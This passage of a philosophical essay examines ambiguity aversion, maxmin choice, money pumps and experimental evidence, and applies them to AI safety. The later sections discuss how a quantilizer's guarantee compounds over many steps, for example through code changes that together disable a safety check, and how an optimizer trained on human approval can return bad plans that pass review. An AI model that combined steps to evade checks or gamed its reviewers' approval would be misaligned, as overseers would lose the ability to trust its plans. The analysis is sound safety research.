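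A naive chooser, who doesn't foresee the swap, loses money in a different way. She starts with a green ticket plus a $1 bonus, trades it for the heads ticket with the $1 charge, and after the news trades that for a plain green ticket. She ends up a dollar poorer than she started, whichever way the coin lands and whichever ball is drawn.

### How this improves on earlier arguments

In 1988 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld proved a similar result for choosers who rank lotteries with stated chances. These choosers use a strong form of backward induction, reasoning from the last choice to the first and assuming that they would choose rationally even at points they could reach only by an earlier mistake. Elga and Gustafsson assume rational choice only at points the chooser can reach without a mistake.

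The economists Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton showed in 1993 that ambiguity-averse choosers who satisfy a modified version of Savage's axioms sometimes depart from their earlier preferences. The new argument does not assume one of those axioms, which requires that a chooser's preference between betting on one event or another never depend on the size of the prize.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein give an example using Ellsberg's urn. A yellow ball pays $100 automatically, and if the ball isn't yellow, the chooser bets on red or black. Beforehand, she plans to bet on black, because she would then win on black or yellow, which has a known two-thirds chance. Once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, red has a chance of at least one third and black might have none, so she bets on red. If she paid $1 for this arrangement, she has paid for a bet on red or yellow that she could have had for free.

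Al-Najjar and Weinstein accepted that someone who foresees the switch avoids this loss, though she would then rather not hear whether the ball is yellow. Elga and Gustafsson's pump works on her too. They present it as an answer to Ellsberg, who had denied that ambiguity-averse behaviour amounts to "throwing away utility". They acknowledge that many philosophers object to inferring irrationality from exploitability, and that a full case would have to answer those objections. A person may also never meet anyone who makes such offers. Free information that arrives between two decisions is much more common, and the coin toss shows that it alone can cause a loss.

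### Keeping the preference by committing to a plan

One reply is *resolute choice*, which means carrying out the plan that looked best at the start. In the ticket example, "hear the news, then keep the heads ticket" is worth $49, more than the $48 from paying to avoid the news. A resolute chooser therefore refuses every offer and escapes the pump. But after hearing the news, she has to keep a ticket she now values at $39 instead of taking one she values at $40.

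In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, the economist Marciano Siniscalchi argues that a theory can have any two of three properties: full freedom in attitudes to ambiguity, later choices that depend only on what can still happen, and later choices that follow the original plan. He thinks which one to give up is a matter of taste.

On his account, a chooser who refuses information gives it up to bind herself to a plan, like a smoker who flushes away cigarettes. If she could bind herself without doing so, information could never hurt her, because she could plan to ignore it. He shows this with a modified urn problem. Without news, she must choose between betting on red-or-yellow and betting on black alone, and can guarantee only a one-third chance of winning. If she will hear whether the ball is yellow and can bind herself, she can bet on yellow when it is and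 on black when it isn't, which guarantees a two-thirds chance. If she can't bind herself, she will switch from black to red when she hears that the ball isn't yellow, and the guarantee falls back to one third.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the comparison with smoking because a craving is a fact about the smoker's body, whereas a decision maker can change how she models uncertainty if she doesn't like the consequences. Siniscalchi answers that a decision maker who keeps her preferences after thinking them over has nothing to be embarrassed about. That is a fair answer to the charge of incoherence, but she still pays for a commitment that an expected-utility maximizer wouldn't need.

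Another reply gives up Learning Elimination. The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff let the chooser discard distributions from her set until the original plan is still the best one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that sunk costs then affect her choices. Suppose she will bet $100 on red or black if the ball isn't yellow, and can first pay a non-refundable fee to win $100 on yellow as well:

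- If the fee is $30, she pays it and plans to bet on black, which guarantees $66.67 − $30 = $36.67. Keeping her money and betting on red would guarantee $33.33.
- If the fee is $40, she keeps her money and plans to bet on red.

She then learns that the ball isn't yellow. The two cases now differ only in money she can't get back, but she bets on black in one and red in the other. To justify black, she has to discard every urn with fewer than 15 black balls, although what she learned rules out none of them. Siniscalchi has misgivings about this approach too, but says that its whole purpose is to let choices depend on context.

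Another option is to allow only uncertainty sets that fit the order in which news arrives. If she will learn whether the ball is yellow, her set must then include a distribution that gives red a chance of 1/9. That contradicts the one thing she is sure of, which is that 30 of the 90 balls are red.

### Robustness in place of ambiguity aversion

Klaus Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the literature hasn't shown ambiguity aversion to be a rational response to ambiguity. He instead proposes *robustness*, under which a chooser ranks one act above another only if every reasonable distribution supports that ranking. When the distributions disagree, she leaves the acts unranked and looks for a choice that doesn't arbitrarily favour one distribution.

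His example is Pascal's wager with many rival gods:

| | The god of that faith exists | Another god exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one faith | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Live a secular life | −10 | −10 | 0 |

The chooser has no reason to favour any faith, so she considers picking one of the m faiths at random. If some god exists, her expected utility is −11 + 20/m. With more than 20 faiths, that is worse than the −10 she gets from a secular life, and if no god exists she gets −1 instead of 0, so the random pick is worse either way. Picking one faith deliberately makes sense only if she gives its god a probability above 5%, and she can't give that much to each of more than 20 gods. Nehring concludes that she should live a secular life.

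If the state bans all the faiths but one, this argument no longer works, because it depended on having equally good rivals to choose from. So removing options she wasn't going to take can change the right choice. Nehring accepts this, although it breaks a standard requirement of rational choice. He says robustness measures how well she can justify picking an option from a particular menu, not how good the option is. If she insists on consistency across menus, she ends up with a version of the maxmin rule, which he calls semi-rational.

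Elga and Gustafsson's proof doesn't apply to Nehring's chooser, because it assumes that a chooser can rank any two acts. Gustafsson argues elsewhere that gaps in a ranking also lead to money pumps. Nehring's proposal keeps a role for unknown chances, but it doesn't defend the maxmin rule.

### Defensive about one uncertainty, bold about the rest

A maxmin chooser takes the worst case only over the distributions in her set. She treats the remaining chances as any expected-utility maximizer would. Soares shows where this can lead with the Game of Drawers, in *Knightian uncertainty*. The chooser faces one of two boxes, doesn't know which, and must open drawer A or drawer B:

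| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,300 (average gain $3) | Gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,500 (average gain $5) | Gain $10 |

If dollars measure utility, drawer A has a worst-case expected value of $3 and drawer B only $2. The maxmin chooser therefore opens A and loses $1,000 with 99% probability, when she could have had a sure gain. Someone who maximizes expected value and thinks the boxes are equally likely would choose B, because she expects $6 from it and $4 from A. She would choose A only if she were instead more than five-sixths sure of facing Box 1.

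Most people would avoid drawer A because losing $1,000 hurts more than the small average gain is worth. A maxmin chooser whose utilities reflect that will avoid it too, so the rule doesn't force her to gamble recklessly. But her utilities, not the minimum taken over boxes, protect her from the likely loss.

The rule can also make her refuse almost anything. Suppose a tennis match is over, and a trusted friend has given her a complicated logical sentence that is true only if a certain player won. She hasn't worked out whether it's true, so she thinks the right probability is either 0 or 1. If both are in her set, she won't stake $1 on either player to win $1 billion, because in the worst case her player has already lost. But Soares points out that doing nothing is also a choice, and the rule gives her no special reason to prefer it if it could be disastrous under some distribution in her set.

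### Which costs reach a soft optimizer

The pump works on a chooser who recalculates the worst case after each piece of news. A quantilizer's designers can instead use a worst-case argument once, to choose a policy that covers every observation the system might make, and the system then follows that policy. In the coin example, such a policy accepts whichever bet the fair coin selects and gains 5 cents on average, whether or not the system sees the toss. The system is resolute because its designers built it that way, and it needs no preference about ambiguity.

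A system that commits in advance can still lose money by being cautious. If the bookie only offers the bet on heads, the policy with the best worst case refuses it, and designers who think heads and tails are equally likely give up an expected 5 cents each time. The reversals can also return if the system recalculates its worst case as it learns, or if the developers recalculate it whenever they retrain the system.

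A wide uncertainty set also makes a fixed policy worse, first by leading to imitation and then, if the set is wider still, to inaction. In the earlier example with ten actions, suppose the proxy's average overestimate, k, is really 0.45. Designers who put it at 4.5 would have the system draw from all ten actions. At the true k, that policy guarantees 5.05, when they could have had 7.5. If they put k at 6, no policy has a guarantee above −0.5, so they would have the system do nothing.

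MIRI warned that a quantilizer's safety depends strongly on the base distribution. A quantilizer will avoid handing its job to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under that distribution. But engineers do build optimizers. If one in 1,000 recorded plans hands the job to a maximizer, and those plans score well, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may choose one 10% of the time.

Repeated decisions weaken a quantilizer's safety guarantee, a problem unrelated to maxmin preferences. For one decision, Taylor's guarantee allows a quantilizer to make an action up to 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Over T independent steps, a whole sequence can become up to (1/q)^T times as likely. Suppose people take a certain risky step one time in ten, and ten such steps in a row cause a disaster, so people would cause it once in 10 billion attempts. If the risky step always has the highest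 score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it every time and is certain to cause the disaster.

| Number of steps | Largest factor for a whole sequence if q = 0.1 at each step | Share of options to draw from at each step to keep that factor at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | top 10% |
| 2 | 100 | top 32% |
| 10 | 10 billion | top 79% |
| 100 | 10^100 | top 98% |

This growth matters for harms that need a particular combination of steps, such as ten code changes that are harmless individually but together disable a safety check. If each step instead does its own harm, the worst-case total grows only in proportion to the number of steps and is at most T × k/q.

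Designers can avoid the compounding by having the system rank complete plans and draw one from the top tenth, which keeps the factor at 10 however long the plans are. But this gives up most of the selection at individual steps. To stay within a factor of 10 over a 100-step plan, a quantilizer that chooses step by step could discard only about the worst 2% of options each time.

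## Whether the case differs for people and for AI systems

A person gives up as much by following the maxmin rule as a machine does, so if only the machine has good reason to follow it, their situations must differ. According to Premise 4, the difference is that strong AI optimizers, unlike people betting on urns, choose among options that a search has made look better than they are.

A person facing Ellsberg's urn makes two choices, each between two bets, and nobody picked those bets because they seem better than they are. If she puts the chance of black at 1/3, she may be wrong by up to 1/3, but her estimate is no more likely to be too high than too low. A strong optimizer, however, picks whichever of a vast number of options scores best on a learned measure, so its estimate for that option tends to be too high.

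This difference is real, but it supports something narrower than ambiguity aversion. An ambiguity-averse person avoids both sides of a bet with unknown odds, although she can't be overrating both. If a search overrates a plan, it underrates a bet that the plan will fail. Selection is therefore a reason to lower the estimated value of the plan the search returned, but not to avoid betting against it.

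### Soares on what remains after suspicion

Soares holds that ambiguity aversion in people is a bias, but distinguishes it from motives that resemble it, such as suspicion. A Bayesian can also be suspicious, as in the rigged urn example.

Loss aversion is another possible explanation for apparent ambiguity aversion. A bettor who picked the wrong player in a one-sided tennis match soon knows it and has to sit through the rest, whereas in a close match they can hope until the end. Someone may pay to avoid sitting through a known loss even if they don't mind unknown probabilities. Soares considers suspicion reasonable and loss aversion a known bias, and thinks people should try to reduce any ambiguity aversion that remains.

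Soares tentatively concedes that, because people are overconfident and underestimate how long their projects will take, imagining the least convenient world may bring their forecasts closer to the truth. But this correction works on only one side of a bet. Suppose a builder thinks a job has an 80% chance of finishing on time, when the true chance is 60%. If she allows for an error of 20 percentage points either way and assumes the worst case, she values a bet on finishing on time as if the chance were 60%, which is correct. But she values a bet on finishing late as if the chance were zero, which is further from the true 40% than her original estimate of 20%.

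### Experiments without a rigger

If suspicion explains most of the aversion, the aversion should shrink when nobody can rig the bet. Charness, Karni and Levin (2012), in *Ambiguity Attitudes*, tested this by giving 272 students six envelopes, each holding 36 slips of paper. The students knew how many slips were red (from 9 to 14) but not how the rest divided between green and blue. For each envelope they chose a colour, and could win $10 if someone drew a slip of that colour. Letting them choose guarded against rigging, because someone who filled an envelope in advance couldn't make both green and blue scarce.

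Only 8% of the students were ambiguity-averse, meaning that they bet on red even when 11 or fewer slips were red, and kept betting on it as the number rose. About 60% were neutral, 12% preferred ambiguity, and the rest followed no consistent pattern. For another 132 students, the experimenters named the colour that could be bet on instead of red, and about 24% of this group were averse.

Suspicion may not explain the whole gap, because a student who can choose between green and blue can also use Raiffa's coin toss, at least mentally. Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, raised this problem and ruled out rigging in a different way. Their subjects hammered nails into a board without knowing what it was for. The experimenters then put the board in a machine where rubber balls would bounce off the nails into black or white bags, and the counts would determine how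 many blue and yellow marbles went into the urn. Nobody, including the experimenters, could know the mix in advance.

Each subject made a single choice between green, which had a known number of marbles, and one other colour. About 40% were ambiguity-averse, roughly the same as in a control group where someone could have manipulated the urn. Oechssler and Roomets surveyed 40 earlier experiments, in which the average was 56.6%. This design therefore suggests that most of the aversion remains when no one could have rigged the urn.

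However, one choice can't distinguish a person who avoids ambiguity from one who thinks yellow marbles are scarce. Binmore and colleagues asked about both of Ellsberg's choices and found that the answers could differ a lot. In the last version of their experiment, 73% of observations looked strongly ambiguity-averse based on the first choice alone, and 48% based on the second.

The experimenters also tried to allay suspicion. They counted out the cards for a practice bet in front of the subjects, shuffled them in a machine and let a subject turn over the winning card. In the statistical model that best fitted the results, people treat the two unknown colours as equally likely but sometimes slip, towards the unambiguous bet 20% of the time and towards the ambiguous one 10% of the time. The model includes no other ambiguity aversion than this small imbalance, and a version without the imbalance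 fitted only somewhat worse.

Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, found no ambiguity aversion. Participants filled one another's urns by choosing between two symbols, such as a heart and a smiley, so the experimenter knew no more than they did. In 14 of 16 sessions, bets on a symbol were more popular than bets on a fair coin, and further sessions with money at stake had similar results. But people may have thought they could guess what their peers would pick. In the first set of sessions, they tended to bet on the symbol they had chosen. Chen accepts that such guesses could have outweighed a small aversion to ambiguity.

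### An unknown urn that can only help

Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, made rigging pointless. In their bet, someone draws a ball from an urn of red and blue balls, puts it back and draws again. The bettor wins $3 if the colours match. If a share r of the balls is red, the chance of winning is

r² + (1 − r)²

This is 50% when the colours are evenly split and higher for any other mix. With 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, for example, it is 52%. The worst a malicious filler could do is split the colours evenly.

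Even so, 44.6% of 708 Americans valued this bet more highly when they knew the urn was evenly split than when they didn't know its contents. On average, people valued the known version 8.5% more. 54.9% preferred an ordinary one-ball bet with an even chance to the unknown two-ball bet, and the average difference was about 17%.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to account for all of this. Jabarian and Lazarus asked 179 of the subjects to value increasingly lopsided urns, and 147 never valued a more lopsided urn below a less lopsided one. The researchers also found no sign that subjects thought someone was changing the urn against them between draws.

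A maxmin chooser would not avoid the unknown urn here, because its worst case is as good as the known urn. So these subjects were departing from the maxmin rule as well as from expected utility. Ellsberg defended his own choices by saying that he distrusted his best estimate of the urn's contents. That defence doesn't justify the subjects' choices, because they needed no estimate to see that the unknown urn was at least as good in this bet.

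Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, give further evidence that people are not maxmin choosers. They analysed how 154 people divided their money among three assets, only one of which paid off with a known chance. One of the models they fitted averages the worst and best cases. A strict maxmin chooser would put all the weight on the worst case, but most subjects' choices fitted a weight only slightly above one half. This model explained 43% of the subjects best, and a model with a single set of probabilities explained 45% best. (The experiment did nothing special to rule out rigging.)

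### What the remaining aversion implies

The share of people who stay averse when rigging is impossible or pointless ranges from 8% to about 45% depending on the design, and Chen's sessions showed none. We can't tell from these numbers whether the aversion is rational. Chen suggests that people apply a good habit, avoiding deals with someone who knows more, where it doesn't belong. If so, their choice in the laboratory is a mistake, even though the habit is worth keeping.

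A mistake of that kind should be fairly easy to correct, but there is a little evidence that it isn't. Charness and colleagues had students discuss their choices in pairs before betting again. Neutral students often persuaded partners who had preferred ambiguity, with 22 of those partners becoming neutral and 9 neutral students coming to prefer ambiguity. When neutral students were paired with averse ones, about as many changed in each direction, with 9 becoming neutral and 10 becoming averse. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with Ellsberg's report that many people stand by their choices. However, standing by a choice doesn't make it rational, and the neutral students also stood by theirs.

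In the urn case, then, premise 4 is right about people. When nobody can rig the bet, neither suspicion nor selection justifies the ambiguity aversion that remains.

### People also choose by noisy estimates

Most human decisions don't resemble a bet on an urn. In 1983 Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins to business students. Each jar held $8, and the students' average guess was only $5.13. The average winning bid was about $10, so winners lost about $2 on average. Although the students as a group underestimated the jars, each jar went to one of the people who had overestimated it most. This is called the *winner's curse*. Each student had made a single guess without searching through options, and selection happened only because the highest bid won.

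Published research has the same problem, because journals favour striking results. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published studies and found effects about half as large, on average, as the originals. Some of that drop may come from differences in how the group ran the studies, but selection for striking results can produce a drop of that size by itself.

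Online experiments show how. Suppose a company tests a change to its website and launches it only if the measured benefit is at least 1.96 standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance. (The standard error is the typical size of the noise in the measurement.)

- If the true benefit is one standard error, the change passes about 17% of the time, and its measured benefit is then 2.5 times the true one on average.
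- If the true benefit is three standard errors, it passes about 85% of the time, and the measured benefit is only 9% too high.

A company that runs small tests and launches whatever passes is selecting on proxy error, with no AI system involved.

Some AI systems choose among only a few options. A chatbot that writes four answers and returns the one with the highest reward is closer to the man comparing three routes to his office than to a system searching a million plans. In Gans's example with three outputs, choosing the best of four raised the average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.84.

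### What matters in place of the human-AI line

The number of options searched matters, but it is a poor guide by itself. If errors are normal and independent, going from ten options to a million only triples the winner's expected error, and the winner's true value keeps rising. The error's tails can matter more, since heavy tails can make extra search useless. The options' unfamiliarity can also matter more, because nobody has checked the proxy on options unlike those people have tried.

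Feedback also matters because it lets a chooser recalibrate. In the earlier search of 1,000 options with normal errors, the winner scores 4.6 on average but is worth 2.3. Someone who makes 25 such choices and learns how each one turned out can estimate the gap of 2.3 with a standard error of about 0.15, then subtract it from later scores. Feedback helps much less with rare disasters. If one chosen plan in 20 ends in catastrophe, she has a 28% chance of making 25 choices without seeing one, and so without learning of the danger.

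The table applies these variables to some of the cases so far.

| Choice | Options or estimates compared | How wrong an estimate can be | Familiarity | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on Ellsberg's urn | 2 | By 1/3 at most, in either direction | High | Immediate, but about one draw |
| Auction of a jar of coins | One guess per bidder | By several dollars | High | Immediate, for the winner |
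| Journals selecting findings | Thousands | By a factor of two or more | Mixed | Slow, through replication |
| Chatbot returning the best of four answers | 4 | Depends on the reward model | Usually high | Frequent, from users |
| AI system searching novel plans | Millions or more | No known limit | Low | Perhaps only after the harm |

The cases between the urn and the novel plans don't divide into human and AI ones. Premise 4 sounds right because those two examples are opposite extremes.

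### Ideal and bounded agents

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt instead distinguishes between agents with unlimited and limited reasoning power. Cotton-Barratt thinks that a fully rational agent would use a single probability distribution and show no ambiguity aversion, but that ambiguity aversion is a very useful heuristic for an agent with limited time and computing power, particularly where other agents who could gain from its losses have shaped the environment.

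Such an agent can also leave some probabilities vague. If it thinks an event has a 10% to 20% chance, and the same action is best throughout that range, it doesn't need to be more precise. If the best action changes within the range, it can ask whether a better estimate is worth the effort.

Cotton-Barratt thinks it is a common mistake to assume that a limited agent should copy the ideal one whenever it knows what the ideal one would do, and gives an example from tax theory. Under certain assumptions, the best possible tax schedule has a marginal rate of zero on the highest income. An official who has all the relevant data but can't work through the calculations might know this, but not know at what income the zero rate should start. Copying that one feature could leave her with a worse schedule overall, so she may sensibly choose one that she knows is wrong in this respect.

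Every AI system is bounded too. A strong optimizer may have far more computing power than a person, but it uses that power to search through more plans, including many that it can't evaluate well. The case for caution depends on how far its ability to find plans exceeds its ability to judge them, and this gap could be larger in a more powerful system. Cotton-Barratt's distinction therefore supports some caution in both AI systems and people. It doesn't single out the maxmin rule, since a heuristic only has to work well enough in the situations where an agent uses it.

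### Handing the choice to an optimizer

So far the optimizer has been the one choosing, but often a person asks a system for a plan and then decides whether to use it. A commenter quoted in *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* advises considering where a set of options came from, which could be an adversary, someone who wants you to choose well, or no intelligent process at all. Another possible source is an optimizer, which offers her a plan because the plan scored well and need not have any goal concerning how well she chooses.

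Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible plans are bad. The person's check passes every good plan and catches 99% of the bad ones.

- If she picks plans at random until one passes her check, the chance that it is bad is about 0.1%.
- Suppose instead that developers trained an optimizer to predict her approval, and that any bad plan she would approve outscores all the good ones because it promises more than an honest plan can. The optimizer returns a bad plan whenever at least one of the 100 would get past her. If her mistakes on different plans are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

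A reviewer runs the same check whether or not an optimizer supplied the plan, and the plan passes either way. But when an optimizer supplied it, her approval is very weak evidence that the plan is good, because the search had already used that approval to pick the plan. Her position is close to that of a bettor whose opponent filled the urn after seeing which bets were on offer.

The optimizer itself may have no reason for concern. In the earlier search, the winning option scores 4.6. If the optimizer is certain that the errors in its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, it forecasts a value of 3.7 and expects no disappointment. The person thinks the standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. A top score of 4.6 among 1,000 options is more than ten times as likely if the errors are the larger size, so seeing it makes her trust the scores less, and she forecasts about 2.4. Both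 maximize expected value, but their forecasts differ because she is unsure how large the errors are.

The delegation view thus reverses premise 4, because it gives the person a reason for caution that the AI system may lack. She would have the same reason if a recruiter or an estate agent had done the search. Her caution can also be justified in ordinary Bayesian terms, as with the rigged urn, because how the plan reached her is evidence about its quality. She can reduce the problem by checking the plan in a way the optimizer was not trained on, or by asking for several high-scoring plans and picking one at random.

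### Three verdicts on premise 4

The case for ambiguity-averse caution differs between situations rather than between people and AI systems. It is stronger for a powerful system searching through unfamiliar plans than for a person betting on an urn that nobody can rig, but people and machines can each be in either situation. A person bidding in an auction against many rivals has more to fear from selection than a chatbot picking the best of four answers.

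Another view is that the case differs between people and AI systems only in degree. The evidence fits this view better, because the effect of selection varies with how large the search is, how heavy-tailed the errors are, how familiar the options are and how good the feedback is. But these differences affect how far to mark down a high score, and a Bayesian can make that adjustment without adopting the maxmin rule.

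Under the remaining verdict, the argument applies to designers who choose a rule, not to agents who follow one. Designers must choose it before they know which plans the system will find. They can't list its errors in advance, and they will get whatever the search selects. They can do a worst-case calculation once, as a quantilizer's designers do, and the system they build doesn't need any attitude to ambiguity.

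This is the most defensible version of the asymmetry, although it too has human counterparts. Some research funders draw lots among applications of similar quality because reviewers can't rank them reliably. This limits the effect of reviewers' errors without requiring any reviewer to be ambiguity-averse.

Soares's concession about overconfidence also applies better to designers than to bettors. Designers who trust their proxy too much are wrong in a known direction, and nobody is asking them to bet against it. In the earlier example with ten actions, suppose they put the average overestimate, k, at 0.05 when it is really 0.45. They would have the system always take the top-scoring action, which guarantees a true value of 5.5. If they distrusted their estimate and multiplied it by four, they would still be underestimating k by more than half, but the system would draw from the top two actions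 and guarantee 7.25.
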